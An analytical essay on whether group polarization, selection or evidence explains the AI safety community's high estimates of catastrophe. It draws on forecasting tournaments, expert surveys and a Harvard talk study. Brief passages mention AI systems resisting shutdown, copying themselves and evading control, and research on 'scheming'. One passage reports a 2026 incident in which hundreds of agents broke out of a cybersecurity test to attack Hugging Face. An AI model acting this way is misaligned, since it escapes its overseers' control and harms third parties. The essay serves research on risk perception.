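Group polarization predicts that discussion will lower estimates of catastrophe in sceptical groups and raise them in worried ones. If group members instead pool the ways a project could fail, estimates should rise in both. If discussion did raise estimates in both, group polarization would be the wrong explanation for the rise.

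### Do members hear mostly one side?

Persuasive arguments theory predicts that discussion will raise a group's estimates of AI risk only if members have more new arguments to share for a high risk than against it. A review by Lamm and colleagues describes a 1971 experiment by Myers and Bishop in which 76% of the arguments in discussion favoured the side that most participants already took. The evidence about AI safety circles is much weaker. It is mostly testimony from members, former members and critics, and none of it measures anyone's estimate before and after a discussion.

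The forecaster Nuño Sempere has written about selection in which arguments people discover and spread, which can favor one side even if nobody suppresses anything. For example, there might be 20 good arguments on each side that nobody has thought of yet, and anyone who looks for arguments on a given side might have a 2% chance of finding each one. If 50 people look for reasons to worry and 5 look for reasons not to, they will find about 13 arguments for a high risk and 2 against it. The imbalance in this example is realistic in one respect, because people who conclude that the risk is negligible usually go and work on something else, while people who find it alarming may make a career of studying it.

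Funding may add to the imbalance. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that most organisations in the field depend on donors who are motivated by the risks of advanced AI and often have strong ties to effective altruism. Since January 2024, the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Many researchers publish on LessWrong without peer review. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed reasons that researchers outside universities give for avoiding academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

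This is better evidence than one person's impressions because it comes from a reporter who interviewed people with different views. But it shows only that members have few professional reasons to seek out opponents, not that they haven't heard from them.

Some critics also complain that people in effective altruism accept weak ideas about AI too readily. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* is a first-hand account in which the writer describes adopting the community's picture of the risk "almost by default" after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* when it came out. He believed it for about a decade, until the work of the physicist David Deutsch changed his mind. His story supports the complaint, but he formed his view after reading a book rather than through group discussion. If many people arrive already convinced, the community will be like-minded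 from the start, and its high estimates will owe less to later discussion among members.

Carla Zoe Cremer, a critic of effective altruism who has worked on existential risk, writes in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* that effective altruists like to work with people who share their values because it is efficient. She expects such groups to be intellectually homogeneous, develop blind spots and get weaker feedback on their mistakes. This is a plausible account of how a pool becomes one-sided, but it concerns the whole movement, not just AI, and she offers no measurements to support it.

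Her second criticism concerns arguments that people know but don't voice. She and Luke Kemp wrote a paper criticising the methods of existential-risk research. In *Democratising Risk*, her post about the paper's reception, she reports that many effective altruists thanked them privately for writing what they would not have dared to write. Some said they had reached the same conclusions independently but did not want their names connected with them.

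If members of a worried group kept their counterarguments to themselves, the group's shift would be larger, as in the earlier worked example. But the people most likely to write to a critic are those who agree with her, so her correspondence cannot show how common silent disagreement is.

### Dissent in public

Other critics state their views on the community's own pages. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, has an *AI risk skepticism* page that collects posts questioning the danger. In 2024 the list included a summary of a paper against the singularity hypothesis and a post by someone who had bet €10,000 that AI would not kill everyone by the end of 2027. Thorstad says he posts on the forum when he can and is glad when others copy his articles there.

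Under persuasive arguments theory, arguments that people already know have no further effect on their views. Someone who has read an AI risk forum for years has probably met the main objections and has little left to learn from either side. The theory therefore predicts only small shifts among long-standing members, and larger ones among newcomers who have so far read only one side.

People may read an objection and still give it little weight. *Epistemics part 2 examples* reproduces an article in which Thorstad argues that effective altruists use striking examples in misleading ways, and that the examples often undermine their case on close examination. The member who posted it concluded that effective altruists need stronger arguments about existential risks. That is a fair response to criticism, but it could also add new arguments to the side most readers already favour.

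Some defenders of the community point to events rather than arguments. A former doubter writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he once dismissed AI as "a nothingburger" and thought a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 was far too optimistic about progress. He now thinks the community was right about the pace, and perhaps even too cautious, but he treats the size of the risk as a separate debate. If members raised their estimates because AI improved faster than they expected, discussion was not the cause. A good record on progress could also lead newcomers to defer to the community's estimates of risk, which the record does not test.

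### Identity and status

A post on the EA Forum also suggests a shared identity. Its writer, who had met AI safety people over several years, describes a worldview that many effective altruists share. According to the post, they expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within a few years, and they discuss how an AI takeover would happen more than whether it would. Some assume that people who disagree have not engaged with the arguments or are reasoning badly.

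The writer presents this as an impression, and readers objected. One replied that people in the wider AI safety field speak more cautiously and also worry about war, inequality and climate change. The writer agreed that the description covered only AI safety people within effective altruism. The writer's main explanation is also selection. People who feel the urgency join, some of them become senior, and they fund and train others who think alike. That could produce a shared view without discussion changing anyone's mind.

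Transformer reports that some researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles live with, date and socialise only with one another. It also quotes a paper on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The paper warns that a small, tight-knit set of overlapping authors wrote most of the research on the subject, with "an ever-present risk of researcher bias and ‘groupthink’". It does not show that groupthink occurred. Longterm Wiki's summary of interviews with 17 AI safety experts lists insularity and groupthink among the movement's mistakes. This evidence is weak because it is second-hand, but the complaint comes from inside the field.

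Dismissive outsiders may have strengthened the sense of belonging. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to view the field as suspiciously as they might view someone recruiting for a religion. According to the review by Lamm and colleagues, Doise found in 1969 that students discussing their own school took more extreme positions when they also had to guess what students at a rival school thought of them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance and did not carry over to their private answers. A hostile audience might therefore change what a group says more than what its members believe.

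It is also unclear which answers earn respect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing brought many researchers into the field, has compared people who accept his arguments but give lower estimates of the risk to naive young scientists who do not know how hard the problem is. Among his admirers, a low estimate could look foolish. But Krueger says that until recently most academics considered alignment research "very fringe", so researchers who want standing in universities have a reason to sound moderate. Safety researchers also have close friends at the companies building AI. The same person may therefore benefit from giving a higher estimate to some people than to others.

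### How far apart members are

If members were under strong pressure to agree, their estimates should be close together. On podcasts about AI safety, however, the YouTuber Robert Miles has given a P(doom) of 90–99%, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz about 70%, the writer Scott Alexander about 20%, and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, 10–20%. In log-odds, these estimates span 6.8, from 10% to 99%. Polarization would have to explain a gap of only 2.5, from an outside view of 2% to a group average of 20%.

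This range is good evidence against a single consensus but weaker evidence against polarization, because people can move in the same direction and remain far apart. The speakers may also mean different catastrophes by "doom". The range probably leaves out the low end, since people who think the risk is below 1%, or who reject the question, seldom appear on such podcasts.

All four speakers' estimates are above 2%, so they are like-minded relative to that figure, but they are divided relative to 50%, with two on each side. If 50% is the relevant reference point, persuasive arguments theory would predict that a conversation between them would go more like the experiments in which opposing camps drew together, because MacAskill could tell Miles reasons for optimism that Miles may have underrated, and Miles could do the same for MacAskill with reasons for pessimism. But if people mostly talk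 with those whose estimates are near their own, the community could contain several groups that each polarize, and its overall range of estimates would stay wide.

Members also argue with people outside the community, and the mechanisms give opposite predictions about the effect. An opponent may supply counterarguments that a like-minded group lacks, or may remind members whom they do not want to resemble. An opponent can supply counterarguments only if they accept the question. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, has debated Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who doubts such scenarios, and asked him how he expected the future to unfold. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan later wrote in reply that this kind of forecasting is meaningful only within the other side's worldview.

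## What happened when groups discussed AI risk under study?

Public debates like the one between Kokotajlo and Kapoor leave no record of anyone's estimate before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such estimates in two studies of AI risk, in 2022 and 2023. The researchers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about the danger could persuade each other; they were not testing for group polarization.

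### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. The rest were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate on short-run questions in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Karger, an economist and one of the organisers, about how the tournament worked.

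In the first of four stages, participants made their forecasts privately. In the second, superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts. The organisers then merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to discuss the questions together. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words in total.

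One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. Karger reported the median answers at the start and the end. The last column is calculated from them.

| Group | First stage | Last stage | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | −0.72 |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | −0.28 |

The gap between the groups more than halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points. In log-odds it shrank by less than a fifth, and the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger said the convergence was statistically significant if one treats the forecasts as independent, but he did not put much weight on it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither group materially changed the other's views. The AI experts' median had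 halved, but the superforecasters may not have caused the fall.

### Did the like-minded teams polarize?

The second stage came closest to testing discussion among like-minded people. The superforecasters' teams fit that description well. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The expert teams were more mixed, because AI specialists worked alongside people who studied nuclear war or pandemics.

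The organisers advertised the tournament on the EA Forum, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The expert teams therefore overlapped socially with the AI safety community, though many of their members did not work on AI.

Karger's comparison uses only the first and last stages, so it cannot show how estimates changed during the second. The AI experts' estimate might have risen from 6% to 9% while they talked only with other experts, then dropped to 3% once they met the superforecasters, which would be a clear case of polarization followed by its reversal. Or it might have fallen steadily from 6% to 3%.

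Whether the tournament's overall results fit the classic rule of polarization depends on the reference point. Relative to 50%, both groups leaned towards human survival and moved further that way, as the rule predicts. But the organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose estimate was 2%. Relative to that, the AI experts leaned towards extinction, so the rule predicts that they would raise their estimates, but they lowered them.

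The public's 2% estimate depended heavily on how the question was asked. When the organisers showed people the probabilities of eight or ten rare events, such as death by lightning, the median estimate fell to one in 30 million. Compared with that figure, even the superforecasters leaned strongly towards extinction, and both groups moved in the opposite direction to the one group polarization predicts. But it isn't clear that one in 30 million is a better measure of what the public thinks. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one that remained, perhaps meaning only that extinction was very unlikely.

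The superforecasters' estimates fell slightly, away from the experts' higher ones. If each group had learned mainly from the other's arguments, the experts' estimates should have fallen and the superforecasters' should have risen. Something that lowered everyone's estimates would fit the results better, perhaps combined with some persuasion of the experts.

### What else could have lowered the estimates?

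Karger suggested that news during the tournament might have reassured the experts, since people were paying more attention to AI safety. Unlike the Finnish immigration experiment, the tournament had no comparison group of experts who made forecasts but stayed out of the discussion, so nobody can separate the effect of news from the effect of discussion. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the publicity that followed played no part.

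Dropout is a more serious problem. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Dropout can lower a group's median even if nobody changes their mind. If seven experts put the risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 20% and 30%, the median is 6%. If the two most worried leave, it falls to 3%.

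Karger agreed that dropout was a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He thought that most of those who left would not have changed their estimates much, and that the final medians were still representative. That may be right, but people can alter a median by leaving even if their own estimates would not have changed.

A median can also fall while the average rises. If three people go from 2%, 6% and 10% to 1%, 3% and 40%, their median halves while their average rises from 6% to 14.7%. So the fall in the experts' median doesn't rule out a rise among the most worried. Medians are still reasonable for estimates like these, because one person at 90% could greatly raise a whole team's average.

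The incentives were unusual as well. Participants voted for the teammates who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate answers to short-run questions. They could not do this for extinction by 2100, so they instead rewarded participants for accurately predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. The organisers mainly reported participants' own estimates of the long-run risk, which carried no payment for accuracy.

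The tournament therefore encouraged careful argument, but it also asked everyone to think hard about others' views, which is how a shift begins in most theories of social comparison. Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Someone who gives 20% partly because she thinks her colleagues would say 15% may lower her estimate on learning that they say 5%. Discussion could then lower a worried group's estimates through the same mechanism that is supposed to raise them. This is only a possibility, because people who overestimate others' worry may just assume that everyone thinks as they do.

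### Arguments and engagement

Under persuasive arguments theory, the explanation would lie in the arguments participants made. Hadshar's summary of the main arguments in all the teams' write-ups lists about 20 for a high risk and 13 against it. Some arguments for a high risk were that an AI might act to prevent its own shutdown, that it would need to succeed only once, and that developers might get only a few chances to make it safe. Some arguments against it were that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, that millions of people live in remote places, and that AI might improve security as well as weaken it.

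If every argument had been equally strong and equally new, estimates should have risen. They fell, which is some evidence against simply counting arguments, but not against the theory. The AI experts had probably already heard most of the reasons for worry, while a point about the logistics of extinction might have been new to them. Also, a summary of all the teams can't show which arguments a particular person heard.

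Many participants may not have heard much useful discussion. Karger followed the discussions as they happened and thought that some were excellent, while others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In other exchanges, a participant would revise their forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten.

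Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described the format as difficult. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, forgetting the details in the meantime, and never feeling connected to a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another said that written comments posted at different times were probably inadequate for such complex topics, and had wanted to set up calls. These exchanges were very different from conversations among people who work together, share houses and go to the same parties. If such ties drive polarization, most of the effect would not have appeared in the tournament.

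Another commenter wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. That would fit self-categorization theory, in which meeting a rival group gives members a reason to hold their position. But the study had no comparison group that saw the same arguments without the team labels, so this explanation is still a guess.

In surveys before and after the tournament, participants also divided an extra $10,000, and separately the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, even though the superforecasters thought it very unlikely to cause extinction. Participants also divided $50 billion on the assumption that nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. The superforecasters put AI first in that division before the tournament and second, behind nuclear weapons, after it. Their probability estimates for AI also fell.

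### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Some critics of the tournament thought the experts had not made the case for concern very well, or that participants had spread their attention across too many subjects. The institute therefore ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 that covered only AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The researchers recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics had given very low estimates in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the participants all read background material, made forecasts, wrote to one another and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours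 on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The catastrophe could be either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world's population stayed below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year. The medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

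| Group | At the start | At the end | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | −0.29 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.18 |

This time each group moved towards the other, as the opposing camps did in Vinokur and Burnstein's experiments, but the movement was small. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points and by only 8% in log-odds. Regression to the mean is not an obvious explanation. The researchers chose the sceptics based on their tournament answers but measured them again at the start of the new study, and they chose the concerned participants by recommendation.

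Even this small convergence may have had little to do with the discussion. Many participants did not attribute their updates to arguments from the project. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. People are not always good judges of what changed their minds, but the explanation is plausible. Someone who expects disaster partly because nobody is taking the problem seriously has reason to worry less when governments start taking it seriously.

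Lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart. Each could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Karger doubted that people who had spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject would have agreed if they had spent 1,000. The long hours did not make the sceptics more extreme, although they must have explained their doubts many times. In the experiments by Brauer and colleagues, speaking seemed to polarize people most when others approvingly repeated what they had said, and the concerned participants would rarely have done that with the sceptics' doubts.

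The two groups agreed more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in almost all economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a severe fall in human wellbeing, was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. They disagreed mostly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

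These 22 people formed two opposing camps on extinction or collapse by 2100, but were close to a single camp on disaster within a thousand years. A theory that predicts how "like-minded" people will shift therefore has to specify the question they are like-minded about. Two people who both think AI will probably be dangerous one day could strengthen that belief by talking and still disagree about whether the danger will come in their grandchildren's lifetimes.

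The institute traced some of the remaining disagreement to broader assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants started from the premise that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. If assumptions like these explain the gap, eight weeks of argument was unlikely to close it. The study cannot show where the assumptions came from. They could reflect temperament, professional training, or years of earlier conversation with people who shared them.

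### When peers change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut it down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR or a similar body reached that conclusion, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of that.

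Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This is the most direct sign in either study that people's estimates depend on what the people around them think.

The institute considered two explanations. People might follow their peers to fit in, or they might infer that people they trust changed their minds because they learned something important. The institute thought the second more likely, though it had not distinguished between them. This is reasonable, since a sensible person would want to know why her best-informed colleagues had become more worried.

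Even well-meant deference can make a group shift too far if its members all respond to the same news. Imagine a group at 20% that reads a report which justifies a rise of 0.2 in log-odds. Each member also adopts half of any rise she sees among the others, on the assumption that they know something she doesn't. If r is the total rise, then

r = 0.2 + 0.5r

which gives r = 0.4. The report justified an estimate of 23.4%, but the group ends at 27.2%. If the news had been reassuring, the same habit would have taken the group too far down. Deference amplifies whatever starts a shift, without favouring worry over reassurance. It would raise a community's estimates over the years only if most of the news pointed that way, or if members paid more attention to colleagues who became more worried than to those who became less so.

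The finding is based on what participants predicted about themselves, not on what they did. Karger said he had seen no good data on whether people can forecast how they will respond to new information. Some people may overstate how much their peers' views would influence them, and others may be reluctant to admit that they would be influenced.

### Do the more accurate forecasters worry more?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on those questions with their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accuracy about the near future gives little indication of which estimates of AI risk to trust.

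The experts did better than the superforecasters on questions about AI, though neither group did well. The organisers had asked about AI systems' scores on three tests and about when one would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which one did in July 2025. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The experts did not have this advantage on other subjects. For example, they were more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

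The lack of correlation between accuracy and worry is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the test could hardly have detected a link. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Karger had also found, before the results came in, that the most and least worried people gave similar answers to most short-run questions, so the outcomes of those questions could not show much difference in accuracy between them.

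The organisers had hoped that skill at predicting other participants' answers might be another sign of accuracy. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of AI extinction by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better on this measure only because they were better at predicting one another, which they may have learned from years of talking to one another. Knowing one another's views well doesn't make those views about AI correct.

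More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including some on which the groups differed more. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have been closer on how fast AI would advance. But both groups in the 2023 study already expected very powerful AI this century and still disagreed about whether it would destroy humanity.

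## Are estimates higher inside the AI safety community, and have they risen?

People inside the AI safety community give higher estimates than most people outside it. It is harder to say whether insiders' estimates have risen, because hardly anyone has asked the same insiders the same question twice.

The best series of estimates comes from people outside the AI safety community. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stayed the same over the first three rounds. One is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak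 a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the results.

People in the AI safety community have answered only separate surveys with different questions. One was conducted at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* describes another, which Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent in 2021 to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, 44 of whom replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, either because there was too little technical safety research or because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential-risk work surveyed attendees, 59 of whom allowed their answers to be published.

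The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In late spring 2026 it asked them about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insiders** | | | | |
| 2008 (historical) | People at the Oxford conference | Superintelligent AI causes extinction by 2100 | 5% | – |
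| 2021 (historical) | 44 people working on long-term AI issues | Future drastically worse, from too little safety research | 20% | 30% |
| 2021 (historical) | The same 44 people | Future drastically worse, from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| February 2026 | 59 people at the summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| **Outsiders** | | | | |
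| 2022 (historical) | Machine-learning researchers | Advanced AI has extremely bad effects, such as extinction | 5% | – |
| About 2022 (historical) | Members of the public | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 2% | – |
| October 2023 (historical) | 1,321 machine-learning researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | Machine-learning researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |
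| Spring 2026 | AI experts on the panel | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 5% | – |
| Spring 2026 | Superforecasters on the panel | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 2.4% | – |

The fairest comparison is between the summit and the December 2024 survey, which asked about similar outcomes. The median answer was 25% at the summit and 10% among the machine-learning researchers surveyed, a gap of 1.1 in log-odds. But the two groups' answers overlap considerably. Half of the summit's respondents answered between 14% and 50%, while Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the researchers' answers ran from 1% to 25%. About a quarter of machine-learning researchers are therefore at least as worried as the typical summit respondent.

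The evidence for a rise among insiders is weaker. Their median estimate went from 5% in 2008 to 20% or 30% in 2021, but the 2008 figure comes from an Oxford conference on every kind of global catastrophe, so many of its participants did not work on AI. From 2021 to 2026 the figures hardly changed. The clearest rise is in the estimate of one person, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

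Outsiders' estimates did not all rise either. In the 2022 tournament, the final medians for an AI catastrophe killing 10% of people were 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters. The machine-learning researchers' median doubled, but the 2026 panel's experts gave less than half the tournament experts' figure, and its superforecasters gave almost the same figure as the tournament's superforecasters. The panel has different members from the tournament, so the lower figure doesn't show that any expert became less worried.

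Most figures in the news come from individuals. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave about 50% with no deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak during a public alarm, so their figures are weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

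### How much do small differences mean?

The public's 2% estimate is an unreliable reference point because it fell to about one in 30 million once people had seen the odds of events like death by lightning. That drop is 13.3 in log-odds, twelve times the gap between the summit and the machine-learning researchers. Measured in percentage points, though, the drop is less than 2 and the gap is 15.

People seem to pick a number that looks small on the scale they are shown, so the difference between the public's 2% and superforecasters' 0.4% deserves little weight unless both groups saw the same list of comparisons. The difference between 10% and 25% is probably more reliable. Someone who has defended an estimate of 25% for years is unlikely to drop it to one in millions after reading the odds of a lightning strike, though nobody seems to have tested this on insiders.

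The public's views look different when a survey asks for words instead of numbers. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Few people would call a 2% chance somewhat likely. Some of the difference may reflect the three years between the surveys, but the public appears either much calmer than the AI safety community or about as worried, depending on which survey a researcher uses.

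### Do people who know more worry more?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. It asked how well they knew certain AI safety ideas and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, which holds that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

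The least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas. Those who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" (a correlation of −0.23) or that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (−0.30). A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, though Field's conclusion describes the relationship as strong. Most of the experts (77%) thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and familiarity had almost no relationship with their answers to that question.

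Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, in which case learning about it would raise concern. It is just as plausible that concern leads people to the research, since those who already worry about AI have a reason to read about instrumental convergence that those who find the subject silly lack.

Joining the community could also both teach people the vocabulary and make them more worried. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported his study. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. By a rough calculation, if these few safety researchers were also about two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, they would produce a correlation of −0.23 even if knowledge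 and concern were unrelated in the rest of the sample.

Field's survey included a small test of whether learning raises concern. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the passages had similar effects. This is only weak evidence against the first interpretation, because the passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

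A longer event did change people's answers. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Eighty-nine people answered both before and after the event, choosing among seven probability ranges. The average changes are calculated from the midpoints of those ranges.

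| How much they had heard about AI risk before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' estimates moved most, as persuasive arguments theory predicts. The drop among the experts comes from only two people. Before the talk, people who had heard more about AI risk did not give significantly higher or lower estimates than the others. This counts against the idea that knowledge in general makes people worry, at least among those who choose to attend such a talk. The newcomers learned largely from an advocate, and a talk by a sceptic might have moved their estimates the other way.

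The study had no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have given higher answers to be polite. The event was mostly a talk and an interview, so the study shows how arguments can affect an audience rather than what happens when members of a group talk to each other.

### New evidence

AI has improved faster than many researchers expected. Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' surveys, the typical researcher's date for a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 one. If faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, estimates of that risk should have risen too.

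Expected progress and estimates of catastrophe did not rise together. The largest jump in expected progress came between 2022 and 2023, when the typical estimate of a catastrophic outcome stayed at 5%. That estimate then doubled to 10% after a much smaller jump in expected progress. Perhaps people need time to work out what faster progress means for risk, or perhaps the two questions measure different worries.

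The size of the rise is easier to explain. When the Forecasting Research Institute told its panel to assume rapid AI progress, both the experts and the superforecasters roughly doubled their estimates, according to Insider.gr. Someone who became convinced that progress would be rapid might therefore double their estimate without group pressure.

The incidents of 2026 cannot explain any of the figures in the table of estimates. In July 2026, some 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The newest surveys in the table date from earlier that year, and the machine-learning researchers answered in December 2024.

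The incidents may have changed minds since then. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 34% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and another 34% chose faster progress. The surveys asked different questions, so the apparent large change is uncertain, and researchers can favour a slowdown without giving a higher probability of extinction.

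An incident should also change insiders' estimates less than outsiders' if the insiders expected it. Someone who thought AI agents acting without authorization was science fiction learns much more when it happens than someone who already expected it. If both groups respond sensibly, the gap between their estimates should shrink.

### Who joins, who leaves and who answers

Before Soares spoke, the Harvard audience's typical answer was in the 40% to 60% range. In 2023, machine-learning researchers had given a median answer of 5% to almost the same question. The Harvard audience was told to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised the answers, and AI had advanced in the meantime. But much of the difference must come from selection, since the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

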